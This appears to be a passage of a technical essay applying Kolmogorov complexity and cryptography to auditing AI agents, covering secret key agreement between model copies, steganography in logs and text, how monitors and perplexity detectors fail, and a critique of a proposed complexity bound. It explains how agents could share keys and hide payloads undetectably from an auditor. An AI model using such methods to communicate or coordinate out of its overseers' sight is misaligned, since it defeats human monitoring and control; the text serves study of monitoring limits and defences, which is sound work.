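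The theorem can be adapted to this case by conditioning every complexity on the weights w, since all three parties have them. Romashchenko and Zimand make the same change for agents that use a long, custom-made protocol the eavesdropper also knows, conditioning on the protocol's description. The longest key then has about I(a:b|w) bits. If the copies' instructions and documents are unrelated, this is close to zero, however large the model is. If both copies have read a confidential file of 10,000 incompressible bits that the auditor hasn't seen, the longest key is about 10,000 bits, and they can use the file as a key without exchanging any messages.

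The two-party theorem doesn't give an exact key length when the auditor has arbitrary side information s that the agents lack, such as a partial record of what each of them has read. The proof of the upper limit still works if every complexity is conditioned on s, so no key can be longer than about I(x:y|s). But the agents may not be able to make a key that long. If x and y are independent n-bit strings and s is x XOR y, then I(x:y|s) is n, but the agents can't make a key, because its length is also limited to about I(x:y), which is about zero. For the corresponding problem in Shannon's theory, Ueli Maurer, Rudolf Ahlswede and Imre Csiszár gave upper and lower bounds in the 1990s, but these don't match in general.

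Building on Muchnik's work, Caillat-Grenier and colleagues study whether an existing key still protects a message when the eavesdropper has side information. Let the message x and the key y be independent random elements of the field with 2^100 elements, and suppose the eavesdropper is an auditor who knows a random line v = au + b that passes through the point (x, y). The line alone gives no information about either x or y on its own. Alice sends the one-time-pad ciphertext p = x + y, which alone gives no information about x. But with both the ciphertext and the line, the auditor can solve p = x + y and y = ax + b for x unless a = −1. They prove that the auditor can use the line to decrypt any ciphertext that Bob can decrypt with y, as long as Alice prepares it without knowing the line.

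The auditor has a more direct method when the agents are two copies of one model. She can record the weights, all inputs and the seeds of all random choices, then rerun the agents to recompute any key they made. The rerun takes about as long as the original run. Key agreement requires the agents to have some information that the auditor lacks, and she can often prevent this by keeping these records when the agents run on her own machines.

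An auditor who tests agents two at a time can miss information shared by a larger group. Suppose three agents each hold a random point of the plane over the field with 2^100 elements, and the three points lie on one line. Any two of the points are independent, so no pair of agents shares any information. Each agent has 200 bits, but because the points are collinear, all three together have 500 bits instead of 600. Romashchenko and Zimand show that if each agent broadcasts 150 bits, all of them can work out all three points and agree on a 50-bit key.

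### Processing a log

The equation that limits the length of a key also limits what the auditor can learn from a log. Let x be the log, let y be something hidden that she wants to know about, and let f be any fixed program that she runs on the log. Putting m = f(x) into I(x:y) = I(m:y) + I(x:y|m) gives

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y), up to a logarithmic error.

Under Levin's non-growth law, filtering, summarising or otherwise analysing a log can't increase its information about y. Using coin tosses in the analysis doesn't help either, except with small probability.

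If the invoice program with the 64-bit trigger processes 10,000 invoices and the trigger never comes up, its log is exactly the same as it would be with any other trigger not among those 10,000 reference numbers. The log therefore contains almost no information about which number is the trigger, and no future method of analysis will extract more from it. The auditor has to examine something else, such as the program's code.

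The error term depends on the length of f. A program with y written into it can output y whatever the log contains, so a detector that the auditor trained on other agents' behaviour may add a lot of information that is not in the log. The law also does not account for computing time. If an auditor inverted the one-way function that hides a password in a log, she could read a password she could not read before, but by this measure she would have gained no information.

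### Shared information with no known source

Suppose the auditor compares two agents' logs and finds that they have much in common. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf worked out in *Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (2010) what she could conclude from this about causes. In their model, strings are the nodes of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, without loops. A fixed machine computes each string x_j from its direct causes and a noise string of its own, and the noise strings are independent of each other. They prove that then

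K(x₁, …, x_m) = K(x₁|c₁) + … + K(x_m|c_m), up to an additive constant,

where c_j is the shortest program for the direct causes of x_j. This is the algorithmic Markov condition. Once the direct causes of a string are known, the strings that it doesn't itself influence give no further help in describing it.

Let s contain all the common causes the auditor knows of, such as the weights and the shared instructions. If these are the only connection between the logs x and y, the condition implies that I(x:y|s) is about zero. If I(x:y|s) is large, her graph is missing a link. Either one agent influenced the other, or both drew on a source she didn't include.

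The missing link may well be innocent, since two agents that start their random number generators from the same seed will produce matching "noise" without any intention to coordinate. The auditor must also limit s to causes of the logs and leave out their effects. If she conditions on a report that some program computed from both logs, she can create shared information where there was none, just as conditioning on x XOR y makes two independent n-bit strings x and y appear to share n bits.

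The condition is a theorem about an idealised model. It does not establish intent, or whether the auditor's list of causes is complete, which is the difficult part in practice.

### Why compressors can't settle the matter

To use any of this, the auditor needs a number for I(x:y). The obvious method is to compress both logs separately and then together. If Z(x) is the length of the compressed file, the estimate is

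Z(x) + Z(y) − Z(xy).

Each term in this estimate is only an upper bound on a complexity, so the estimate, like the one for Ruffini's gap, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on I(x:y).

A compressor's estimate of shared information can be far too low. For example, gzip finds repetitions only within the last 32 kilobytes. If x and y are the same million random bits (125 kilobytes), the first copy is out of range by the time gzip reaches the second, so the estimate is about zero instead of a million bits. A better compressor would detect the copy. But if Alice's log is a million random bits and Bob's is the same log encrypted with a pseudorandom pad from a 256-bit seed, the logs still share close to a million bits, and no feasible compressor will detect this.

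The estimate can also be far too high. If both logs contain the first million binary digits of π, a good compressor can't shorten either log alone but can encode the second as a copy of the first, so the estimate is a million shared bits. The true figure is at most the length of a short program that computes those digits. The two agents might share only an interest in π and have computed the digits independently.

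Conditioning on common causes makes this even harder, because the compressor would also have to use everything that the weights and instructions imply about the logs.

To show that I(x:y) is large, the auditor needs a lower bound on some complexity. By Chaitin's theorem, she can't prove one for a long string by examining it, but she can get one by producing the string herself. Suppose she tosses a coin 1,000 times and gives the result r only to Alice. If she later finds a program of fewer than 960 bits that outputs r from Bob's log, information has almost certainly passed from Alice to Bob, because the probability that such a program exists is below 2^(−40) if the log is independent of r. Failing to find such a program doesn't rule out a leak, since Bob's log might contain r in encrypted form.

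### Eavesdroppers with limited time

The results so far assume an eavesdropper with unlimited time. Agents can do much better against a real eavesdropper, whose time is limited, and they don't need any shared data. In the key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, the prime p and the number g are public. Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, Bob picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p, and both compute the key, g^(ab) mod p. With unlimited time, anyone could find a from g^a mod p, so K(key|transcript) is close to zero and the key isn't secret in Romashchenko and Zimand's sense. But nobody has published a fast way to find a on an ordinary computer if p is large and well chosen.

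As far as anyone knows, such protocols need stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. Ball, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov Comes to Cryptomania*, count only a handful of candidate problems to base them on. A quantum computer could solve those from number theory, and the others are closely related to each other. So Ball and colleagues looked for a problem without obvious algebraic structure whose hardness is exactly what key agreement requires, and found one about Kolmogorov complexity.

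Their starting point is a conversation between two programs. The interactive complexity IK^t(π; x; y) is the smallest total length of two programs that, when they exchange bits with each other for at most t steps, produce the transcript π and end with the outputs x and y. The task is to tell apart two kinds of triples (π, x, y), with each string n bits long:

- those with IK^t(π; x; y) ≤ K(π) + 10 log₂ n
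- those with K(π, x, y) ≥ K(π) + 50 log₂ n

Both cases assume the promise that a fast program of at most log₂ n bits can compute x from y, and another can compute y from x. Take n = 1,000,000. In one case, two programs can hold the conversation and produce the outputs, and their total length is at most about 200 bits more than it takes to describe the transcript. In the other, the outputs add at least about 1,000 bits to the description, even with unlimited computing time.

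Ball and colleagues prove that secure key agreement is possible if and only if this task is hard in the worst case, meaning that every feasible algorithm fails on at least one triple of each sufficiently large length. In the protocol they build from this hardness, Alice and Bob each pick a random program and let the two programs interact. Bob then applies a very short random program to his output, in case it differs slightly from Alice's, and Alice sends a short hash of her output. If Bob's result has the same hash, he uses it as the key and Alice uses her output; otherwise both use a string of zeros. The keys are often trivial, but the protocol gives Alice and Bob a slight advantage over the eavesdropper, which known methods turn into a fully secure protocol.

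An eavesdropper who could nearly always guess the key would also solve the task. The test is to give her π and a hash of x and check whether she guesses x. If she does, then π, the hash and her own short program together describe x, so the outputs can't add 50 log₂ n bits to the description. Conversely, if two short programs generate the triple, then random programs generate it relatively often. She can fail on only a few such triples, so any triple she fails on belongs to a short list and therefore has a shorter description than the first condition allows.

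If the promise allows programs of 55 log₂ n bits instead of log₂ n, the task is hard if and only if one-way functions exist. Whether one-way functions are enough for key agreement therefore depends on whether the version with the looser promise reduces to the stricter one. Bauwens and Loff (2025), in *Key-agreement exists if and only if …*, later gave a shorter proof of a stronger result. They require the two programs to end with the same output, which makes the promise unnecessary.

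Like the equivalence for K^t, these theorems concern ever longer strings, so they don't establish how secure a particular key is. But if key agreement is possible, two agents with private coins and no shared data can agree on a secret key even while a time-limited auditor reads every message. The auditor would still see them exchange long random-looking numbers and could forbid it, in which case the agents would have to hide the numbers in ordinary text.

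## Perfect steganography and what it costs

Agents that have to hide numbers in ordinary text need steganography, the practice of concealing that a secret message exists, whereas encryption conceals only its content. The standard example comes from Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, planning an escape in letters that a warden reads. If the warden suspects a hidden message, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Alice can hide a great deal in some kinds of text without giving the warden any statistical evidence, but for other kinds she would need a stegosystem too long for anyone to write down.

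### Measuring how detectable a payload is

A stegosystem consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a payload into a stegotext, sometimes using a covertext and a secret key, and the decoder recovers the payload. The payload normally looks like random bits, because Alice encrypts her message before she hides it.

Let P_C be the probability distribution of covertexts and P_S that of stegotexts. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses, that a text came from P_C or that it came from P_S. He measures security by the relative entropy of the two distributions:

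D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)).

D is zero exactly when the distributions are the same, which makes the stegosystem perfectly secure. If D is small but positive, the warden still can't avoid mistakes. Suppose he never accuses an innocent writer and misses a fraction β of the stegotexts. He then gives the verdict "innocent" with probability 1 under P_C and β under P_S. Reducing a text to a verdict can't increase relative entropy, so log₂(1/β) ≤ D, and β is at least 2^(−D). For D = 0.01 bits, he misses at least 99.3 per cent of the stegotexts.

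Relative entropy adds up over independent choices. Suppose people write "big" 80 per cent of the time and "large" 20 per cent, while Alice writes each half the time because her payload bits are random. Each choice contributes

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits,

so forty choices contribute about 11 bits, and a hundred letters with forty choices each about 1,100. A warden who keeps the letters will catch her.

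If Alice knows the 80/20 split, she can avoid this by running a compression program backwards. An ideal compressor for such choices turns them into random-looking bits, so the matching decompressor turns random bits into choices with an 80/20 split. She then hides about 0.72 bits per choice, which is the entropy of the split, so a letter carries about 29 bits instead of 40. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a joint distribution of payload and text in which the payload on its own is random and the text on its own has the distribution P_C.

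Alice seldom knows P_C, though. Nobody has a table of the probabilities of all possible photographs or emails.

### Hiding bits in the order of letters

Boris Ryabko and Daniil Ryabko found a perfectly secure method for a sender who doesn't know the probabilities. In its simplest form, which they give in *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, Alice only needs to know that the symbols are independent draws from one distribution. She takes a covertext from the source and splits it into pairs. If the two letters of a pair are the same, she leaves them alone. If they differ, she puts them in alphabetical order to send a 0 and in reverse order to send a 1. The Ryabkos' own example hides the payload 01100:

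| Drawn from the source | aa | bc | cc | ac | bb | ba | ba | cb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bit | – | 0 | – | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sent to Bob | aa | bc | cc | ca | bb | ba | ab | bc |

Bob skips the double letters and reads the payload from the order of the rest.

To prove that the distribution hasn't changed, let μ(a) be the probability of the letter a. The source produces the pair ab with probability μ(a)μ(b), and ba with the same probability. Alice sends ab if the source produced either of them and the payload bit is 0, so

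Pr[Alice sends ab] = ½ · (μ(a)μ(b) + μ(b)μ(a)) = μ(a)μ(b).

That is the probability ab had originally. The calculation for ba is the same, and double letters pass through unchanged. Since the pairs are independent of each other, and so are the payload bits, the stegotext has exactly the same distribution as a covertext, so D = 0. John von Neumann had used the same symmetry to get fair tosses from a biased coin.

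The proof requires payload bits that are truly fair and independent, which a one-time pad guarantees. If Alice uses an ordinary cipher instead, the warden could in principle detect the hidden message, but no feasible test would.

A pair carries one bit unless its letters match, which they do with probability Σμ(a)². The yield is therefore ½(1 − Σμ(a)²) bits per letter, or one third of a bit for three equally likely letters. A text of 1,000 such letters carries about 333 payload bits. Its entropy is 1,000 · log₂ 3, or about 1,585 bits, so this method uses 21 per cent of it.

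Alice can hide much more by using longer blocks. Suppose a block contains a, b and c once each. Its six possible orders are equally likely, but six isn't a power of two, so Alice splits them into a group of four, which stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a group of two, which stand for 0 and 1. If the source produced an order in the first group, she sends the order in that group that matches her next two payload bits. If it produced one in the second group, she sends the one that matches her next bit. Each order still has a probability of one in six, and the block carries 5/3 bits on average. In general, a block with N possible orders carries more than log₂ N − 2 bits on average. If Alice treats all 1,000 letters as a single block, she can hide about 1,570 bits, nearly the whole entropy of the text.

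Letters in real text are not independent. In English, u nearly always follows q, and a sender who shuffled letters would soon produce a q followed by something else. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2011) extends the method to sources with a finite memory, where the probability of each letter depends only on the k letters before it. Two texts from such a source are equally likely if they begin with the same k letters and contain every string of k + 1 letters the same number of times. For k = 1, "abaca" and "acaba" are equally likely, since both begin with a and contain ab, ba, ac and ca once each. As before, Alice replaces each block with an equally likely one whose place in the list encodes her payload. She also leaves the first and last k letters of each block unchanged, so that the joins between blocks keep the right probabilities.

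They prove that this stegosystem is perfectly secure and that, for a finite alphabet, the number of payload bits per letter approaches the entropy of the source as the blocks get longer. All Alice has to know about the probabilities is an upper limit on the memory k.

The method needs a secret key only to encrypt the payload before hiding it. The warden can know exactly how the method works and run Bob's decoder on every letter, and he will get random bits whether or not Alice put them there. Suppose the auditor's million-bit log consists of independent sensor readings, each of which is a 1 with probability 90 per cent. An agent can hide about 90,000 bits in the log by reordering neighbouring readings. If the auditor suspects this and decodes the log, she will find about 90,000 random bits, as she would in a log with nothing hidden in it.

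### Sources that resist hiding

But Ryabko and Ryabko also prove that perfect security sometimes requires a very complex stegosystem. For every rate δ > 0, there are sources of n-bit texts with an entropy of at least n − 1 bits for which any perfectly secure stegosystem that hides an average of δn bits per text must have a Kolmogorov complexity exponential in n.

The proof is an incompressibility argument. Let X be a set that contains exactly half of all n-bit strings and has the highest possible complexity. A table with a 1 for each string in X and a 0 for every other string specifies the set in 2^n bits. By counting, most sets of this size have no description that is much shorter. The source picks a member of X at random, so its entropy is n − 1 bits.

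Perfect security requires Alice to send only members of X, since any string outside X would reveal that she is hiding something. To hide a message, she must usually replace the string she drew with another member of X, so her encoder must contain a lot of information about which strings are in X.

To make this exact, we count the strings in X that Bob decodes as a payload. Each string carries at most n − 1 bits, so for the average to be δn bits, at least a fraction δ of X must carry a payload. At least half of those strings have payloads with the same first bit, which we can assume is 1. The set Z of strings in X whose payloads start with 1 therefore contains at least a fraction δ/2 of X.

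Someone who has the stegosystem and a list of X without Z can rebuild Z. She runs the encoder on every string in her list with every payload that begins with 1, adds the results to the list, and repeats this with the longer list until nothing new appears. All the results belong to X because the stegosystem is perfectly secure.

Let R be the set of strings still missing. All of R lies in Z, so the encoder can output a member of R only for a payload beginning with 1. It must also start from a string in R, because she has already tried all the others. The chance of an output in R is therefore at most half the chance of drawing a string in R. Perfect security requires the two chances to be equal, so both are zero and R is empty.

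The list of X without Z and the stegosystem together thus determine X, which has a complexity of about 2^n bits. The list is easier to describe than X because it contains noticeably fewer than half of all strings, so its table has unequal numbers of ones and zeros and can be compressed. The stegosystem must contain the remaining information. For δ = 0.1, the list contains at most 47.5 per cent of all n-bit strings, and its table can be compressed by about 0.18 per cent. The stegosystem must therefore be at least about 0.0018 · 2^n bits long. A stegosystem that hides an average of ten bits in a 100-bit text would need more than 10^27 bits.

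The 2009 conference paper, *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography*, has a gap in this proof that the later version closes. It also considers two possible ways around the limit. The first is a secret key shared by Alice and Bob, which doesn't help unless the key is exponentially long. The second is for Alice to draw many covertexts and send one that already encodes her payload, but for some sources she would need exponentially many draws.

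### Is natural language such a source?

Ryabko and Ryabko write only that "it seems likely" that texts in natural languages, and perhaps photographs, behave like the sources in their theorem. They add that it is apparently very hard to hide a message in a given text without making it sound unnatural.

The theorem doesn't support this conjecture, because it shows only that hiding messages is hard in some sources, and those sources are very complex. If a program of s bits could list the members of X, Alice could number them and send the one that matches her payload, as she does with the orders of a block. This stegosystem would be only slightly longer than s bits. The exponential length of the stegosystem in the theorem comes entirely from the complexity of X.

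Suppose a program of 10^18 bits could simulate a person writing letters, tossing coins wherever the person's choice is unpredictable. With unlimited time, one could use this program to compute the probability of every possible letter and build a stegosystem about as long as the program. The theorem's bound is two billion times that length even for 100-bit texts, which are only about a dozen characters long. So if a program of roughly 10^18 bits can simulate people, natural language is not the kind of source the theorem describes. Alice's difficulty is that she doesn't have the program and couldn't run it for long enough, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure either obstacle.

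### Writing several drafts

A sender who can't describe her source may still be able to draw from it. Alice can write innocent letters, so she can write several versions of the same sentence and choose among them. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) builds a theory on this. It requires only that no feasible test can tell stegotexts from covertexts, not that the two have the same distribution. The warden may know the method and the distribution of covertexts, and may even choose the payloads, but he doesn't know the key that Alice and Bob share.

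The key selects a pseudorandom function, which assigns each sentence a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. To send the bit m, Alice drafts a sentence. If the function assigns m to it, she sends it. If not, she writes a second draft and sends it whatever its bit.

Let p(d) be the probability that she would write the sentence d in an innocent letter, and suppose first that the function is truly random. She sends d if it is her first draft and has the right bit, or if the first draft has the wrong bit and d is the second draft. Each case has probability ½p(d), so the total is p(d), as in an innocent letter. A pseudorandom function may change the distribution slightly, but a warden who could detect the change in feasible time could also tell the function from a random one.

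If the two drafts always differ, Bob gets the right bit three times out of four, so Alice sends each bit several times and he takes the majority. In a faster version, the function assigns w bits to each draft, and Alice keeps writing drafts until one's bits match the next w bits of her payload, which takes about 2^w drafts. Hiding forty bits takes about 80 drafts if she hides one bit in each of forty sentences, but would take about a trillion if she hid them all in a single sentence.

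The number of drafts can't be reduced much if the sender knows nothing about the source beyond its samples and a bound on its entropy. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proves that such a sender needs at least about 2^w/5.4 samples to hide w bits in each document securely and reliably, which is still about 200 billion for forty bits. The theorem is a counterpart to the Ryabkos' result on repeated draws, but it applies to a stegosystem that has to work for a whole family of sources. Hiding bits in any one of them may be easy for a sender who knows that source well.

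Hopper and colleagues conclude that, for parties who can draw from the source, secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions exist. Two 2016 papers by Sebastian Berndt and Maciej Liśkiewicz qualify this. *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* describes a stegosystem that is secure without any unproved assumption but doesn't run in polynomial time. *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography* constructs a source for which one-way functions make hiding harder.

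That source emits random messages, each with a digital signature that anyone can check. Alice can ask for as many signed messages as she has time for, but she can't sign anything herself. If she collects a million of them, she can hide at most 20 bits by choosing which one to send. To hide much more, she would have to send a signed message she hadn't collected, which means forging a signature. If one-way functions exist, so do secure signatures, and then no fast stegosystem can hide more than a logarithmic number of bits per message in this source.

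The equivalence with one-way functions does hold for sources that a fast program can imitate. Hopper and colleagues also show that a sender who can hide messages securely without drawing any samples must already have such a program. The program is her encoder, whose outputs pass for innocent texts when she gives it random keys and payloads.

Language models are on the permissive side because a sender who runs one can compute the probability of every possible next word. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) uses these probabilities to hide payloads that grow in proportion to the length of the text. No feasible test can detect the payloads without the key.

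### What a monitor can do with text alone

Against a perfectly secure stegosystem, every test flags stegotexts exactly as often as it flags covertexts. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of covertexts will catch 1 per cent of stegotexts, which is no better than flagging texts at random. Unlimited computing time and complete knowledge of the source and the method don't change this. More texts don't help either, because the relative entropy between the covertext and stegotext distributions stays at zero however many texts the monitor sees.

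This guarantee is a theorem that rests on idealised assumptions, and an agent loses it if its model of the source is slightly wrong. Suppose the agent hides bits in the order of paired temperature readings, which it takes to be independent. But the room is warming up, so in logs without a payload the second reading is higher in 60 per cent of unequal pairs. Hiding the payload lowers this to 50 per cent. Each unequal pair then adds 0.029 bits of relative entropy, and 10,000 of them add 290 bits, which is ample evidence for an auditor who can compare the agent's logs with payload-free ones.

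An auditor without honest logs can't make that comparison. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) lists this as a shortcoming of the classical definitions, since nobody has a reference distribution for the reasoning that language models write out. It proposes detecting hidden messages by their effects. If Bob acts on information that he could only have got from Alice's letter, the warden has evidence of a hidden message even if the letter is statistically indistinguishable from an innocent one. The warden must be able to watch Bob as well as read the letters, and this method can't detect a payload that Bob hasn't used yet.

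A monitor that is allowed to change the text has more options. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a hidden message. If the order of the readings in a log doesn't matter to its honest users, the auditor can sort them. There are only 501,501 sorted lists of 1,000 letters from a three-letter alphabet, so at most 19 of the 1,570 payload bits could get through. Replacing every message with a fresh draw from the source would remove the payload completely, but the messages would no longer serve their original purpose.

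Hopper and colleagues work out how much hidden information can get through between these extremes. Suppose the warden may replace one document with another only under certain rules, and that under these rules no single document can replace more than a fraction δ, by probability, of what Alice might have written. A stegosystem that has to work for every such source can carry at most about log₂(1/δ) bits per document, and they construct one that comes close to this limit for sources that a fast program can imitate. For example, if the warden paraphrases each sentence but must keep its meaning, and no paraphrase covers more than one in a thousand of the sentences Alice might have written, she can still send about ten hidden bits per sentence by encoding them in the meaning rather than the wording.

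Even a monitor that can't detect a payload can limit its size. In a perfectly secure stegosystem, the text and the key together determine the payload, and the text has the same entropy as innocent text, so the average payload can't exceed that entropy. An agent that can only choose among sixteen replies can hide at most four bits in each. If it has to approve or reject an invoice by fixed rules, only one answer is correct, so it can't hide anything in that answer without making a mistake that the auditor can find. A free-text comment on the same invoice might have room for hundreds of bits.

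## Does a hidden message make a text more complex?

A perfectly secure stegosystem defeats every monitor that compares probability distributions. Kolmogorov complexity applies to single texts, though, and a letter with a payload would seem to contain more information than the same letter without one. A theorem proposed in March 2026 turns this intuition into a formula. If a covertext M₁ and a stegotext M₂ have the same meaning, and M₂ carries the payload P, then supposedly

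K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n),

where n is the combined length of the messages. Any payload of more than trivial size would then make a text more complex, however cleverly the sender spread it out. But the proof contains an error, and the bound is false in general.

### The error in the proof

The proof counts two messages M₁ and M₂ as having the same meaning, or identical semantic load, if short programs can compute each of them from some common string S, so that K(M₁|S) and K(M₂|S) are both O(1). Any two messages meet this definition, because S can be the two messages written one after the other, and a short program can extract either. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish messages that share a meaning from messages that don't.

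Step 1 of the proof goes from K(M₂|S) = O(1) to K(S|M₂) = O(1), which doesn't follow. Being able to find a novel's first letter from its text doesn't let you reconstruct the novel from that letter. If S is the pair of messages, computing S from M₂ means recovering the original covertext from the stegotext, and nothing in the definition makes that possible.

A stricter definition could require short programs in both directions, from each message to S and from S to each message. Then M₁ would determine S, S would determine M₂, and Bob's decoder would get P from M₂, so the covertext M₁ would already determine the payload P. But Step 5 adds K(M₁) and K(P) as if the two strings were independent. Under the stricter definition, the theorem would therefore cover only payloads of almost no complexity.

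A different repair does give a true statement. Let S be only the meaning of the letter, and suppose that a short program can extract S from M₂ and that P is independent of S. Since M₂ determines both,

K(M₂) ≥ K(S) + K(P) − O(log n).

A text with a hidden payload (a stegotext) must encode both its meaning and the payload. A text without one (a covertext) also encodes more than its meaning, because its author had to choose some wording. Hiding a payload therefore raises the complexity only if the payload needs more bits than the original choice of words did.

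### When the bound holds

The proposed bound holds if short programs can recover both P and M₁ from M₂, and if M₁ and P share almost no information. Since M₂ determines the pair, K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁,P) − O(log n). By the definition of mutual information, K(M₁,P) = K(M₁) + K(P) − I(M₁:P), and I(M₁:P) is negligible. The bound still holds if Bob needs a secret key to recover the two strings, as long as they are independent of the key as well as of each other.

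Some systems meet these conditions. *Computation and Critical Transitions of Rate-Distortion-Perception Functions With Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) describes reversible data hiding, in which the receiver recovers both the message and the original cover exactly. Suppose the auditor's million-bit log consists of independent readings, each a 1 with probability 90 per cent. An ideal compressor shrinks the log to about 469,000 bits, and an agent can fill the remaining 531,000 with encrypted payload. Bob can recover both the payload and the original log, and the log's complexity rises to about a million bits, as the bound requires. However, the auditor will easily notice the change, because the proportion of ones falls from about 90 per cent to about half.

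More careful reversible methods make smaller changes and can keep the statistical difference small, but none can be perfectly secure. The stegotext determines both the covertext and the payload, so its entropy is at least the sum of theirs. Perfect security requires stegotexts to have the same entropy as covertexts, which leaves no entropy for the payload. *Emerging Applications of Reversible Data Hiding* (2018) discusses the search for methods that combine reversibility with undetectability, to store data secretly on a medium that must later return to its original state. Ordinary steganography, as the same survey notes, irreversibly destroys the original cover, so the condition that Bob can recover M₁ usually fails.

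### A payload can replace randomness

Ryabko and Ryabko's method of reordering letters gives a simple counterexample to the bound. In a text of 1,000 independent letters from a three-letter alphabet, Alice can hide about 1,570 random bits. The covertext typically has a complexity of about 1,585 bits. According to the proposed bound, the stegotext would need at least

1,585 + 1,570 = 3,155 bits,

less a logarithmic term. But there are only 3^1000 texts of this length, so a program can specify any of them in about 1,585 bits plus a constant. The logarithmic term can't make up the difference, because the gap grows in proportion to the length. For a million letters it would be more than 1.5 million bits.

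The order of the letters in the covertext was already random. Alice replaces it with an order that looks just as random but encodes her payload. Bob can read the payload, but neither he nor anyone else can recover the original order from the stegotext.

The bound still fails when there is a limit on how much Alice may change. *Steganographic Codes* gives the capacity for hiding as the largest conditional entropy of the stegotext given the covertext, within a limit on distortion. If the covertext is a million coin tosses and Alice may change 11 per cent of them, this capacity is about 500,000 bits. Her stegotext is still a list of coin tosses, so its complexity is about a million bits, the same as the covertext's.

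A non-trivial payload doesn't always make a text more complex. The prisoner's choices between synonyms can raise the letter's complexity, lower it or leave it unchanged. If he normally writes "big" every time, forty choices that encode random bits add about 40 bits. If he normally picks "big" 80 per cent of the time, his choices already have about 29 bits of complexity, and replacing them with 40 random bits adds only 11. If he runs the payload through a decompressor so that his choices keep the 80/20 split, he adds nothing. And if he replaces his usual choices with an unencrypted payload of forty zeros, the letter becomes simpler.

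The proposed theorem is meant to complement Ryabko and Ryabko's result on sources in which messages are hard to hide, but their lower bound is on the length of the stegosystem, not on the complexity of the texts it produces.

### Language models as compressors

Since nobody can compute K, a monitor who hopes to see an increase needs a substitute. Language models are an obvious choice. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) states the standard link between prediction and compression. An optimal code based on the model stores a text x in

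log₂ (1/P(x)) bits,

where P(x) is the probability that the model gives the whole text. Rare words cost many bits and predictable ones cost few. Perplexity measures the same thing per token: its logarithm is the average cost of a token.

These codes work well even on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text. The model compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their raw size, against 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC.

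The code length is an upper bound on K(x|model), the complexity of x for someone who already has the model. It is useless as a bound on K(x) for a single letter, because that bound must also include the model, and 70 billion weights at 16 bits each take up more than a trillion bits. A monitor who compares two texts under the same model can ignore the model's size. But the difference between two upper bounds can still be far from the true difference in complexity, as with Ruffini's gap.

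The prisoner's letter shows what perplexity can detect. For a model that knows his 80/20 habit, an innocent choice costs 0.72 bits on average. If he picks each word half the time, a choice costs

½ log₂(1/0.8) + ½ log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.32 bits.

Over forty choices, the code length rises by about 24 bits but K by only about 11, because the model's probabilities are wrong for this writer. A monitor who examines just those forty choices would probably notice. If she looks only at the perplexity of the whole letter, and the letter takes 10,000 bits to encode, the extra 24 bits lengthen the code by about a quarter of one per cent, far less than the normal variation between letters.

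So compressors and perplexity can reveal a hidden message if it makes the text less like what the source would produce, but not if Alice first encrypts the message and then fits it to the source's probabilities. Her choices then take exactly as many bits to encode under the model, on average, as innocent ones.

Perplexity also changes for reasons unrelated to hidden messages. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), which presents a detector of machine-written text, is based on the observation that people write more surprising text than language models do. If Alice asks a model to rewrite her letter around a payload, the letter's perplexity may therefore fall, even though it now contains a hidden message. An odd topic raises perplexity. *DACTYL* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, which produces unusual word combinations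 even though no human wrote the text.

The Binoculars score is meant to correct for unusual topics. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one language model by a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predicted tokens are under a second model. If the topic makes every continuation hard to predict, both numbers rise and the ratio changes little. This helps to separate human from machine writing, but it takes the score further from K, because the ratio, unlike the log-perplexity, doesn't correspond to the length of any description of the text.

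### The Binoculars experiment

The paper that proposed the complexity bound nevertheless used the Binoculars score to look for the predicted increase. It compared 300 stegotexts, in which a language model had hidden a payload using a method based on colours, with a paraphrase of each. The stegotexts averaged 1.649 and the paraphrases 1.338. The probability of so large a difference by chance was less than one in a million (paired t-test, t = 5.11).

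The difference is real but is a poor way to detect hidden messages. The stegotext had the higher score, as predicted, in 190 of the 300 pairs (63.3 per cent). Someone who always picked the higher-scoring text as the one with the hidden message would be right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A monitor also seldom has such a pair to compare. The value of t implies that the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 1.05, more than three times their average of 0.31.

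More seriously, the theorem compares a stegotext with its original covertext, and the experiment didn't. Paraphrasing can lower the score by itself if the paraphraser replaces unusual wording with what a language model would normally write. Separating this effect from the payload's would require paraphrasing innocent texts in the same way and measuring how far their scores fell. Even a positive result from a fair comparison would show only that this particular method leaves traces. The counterexample with 1,000 letters would still refute the general bound.

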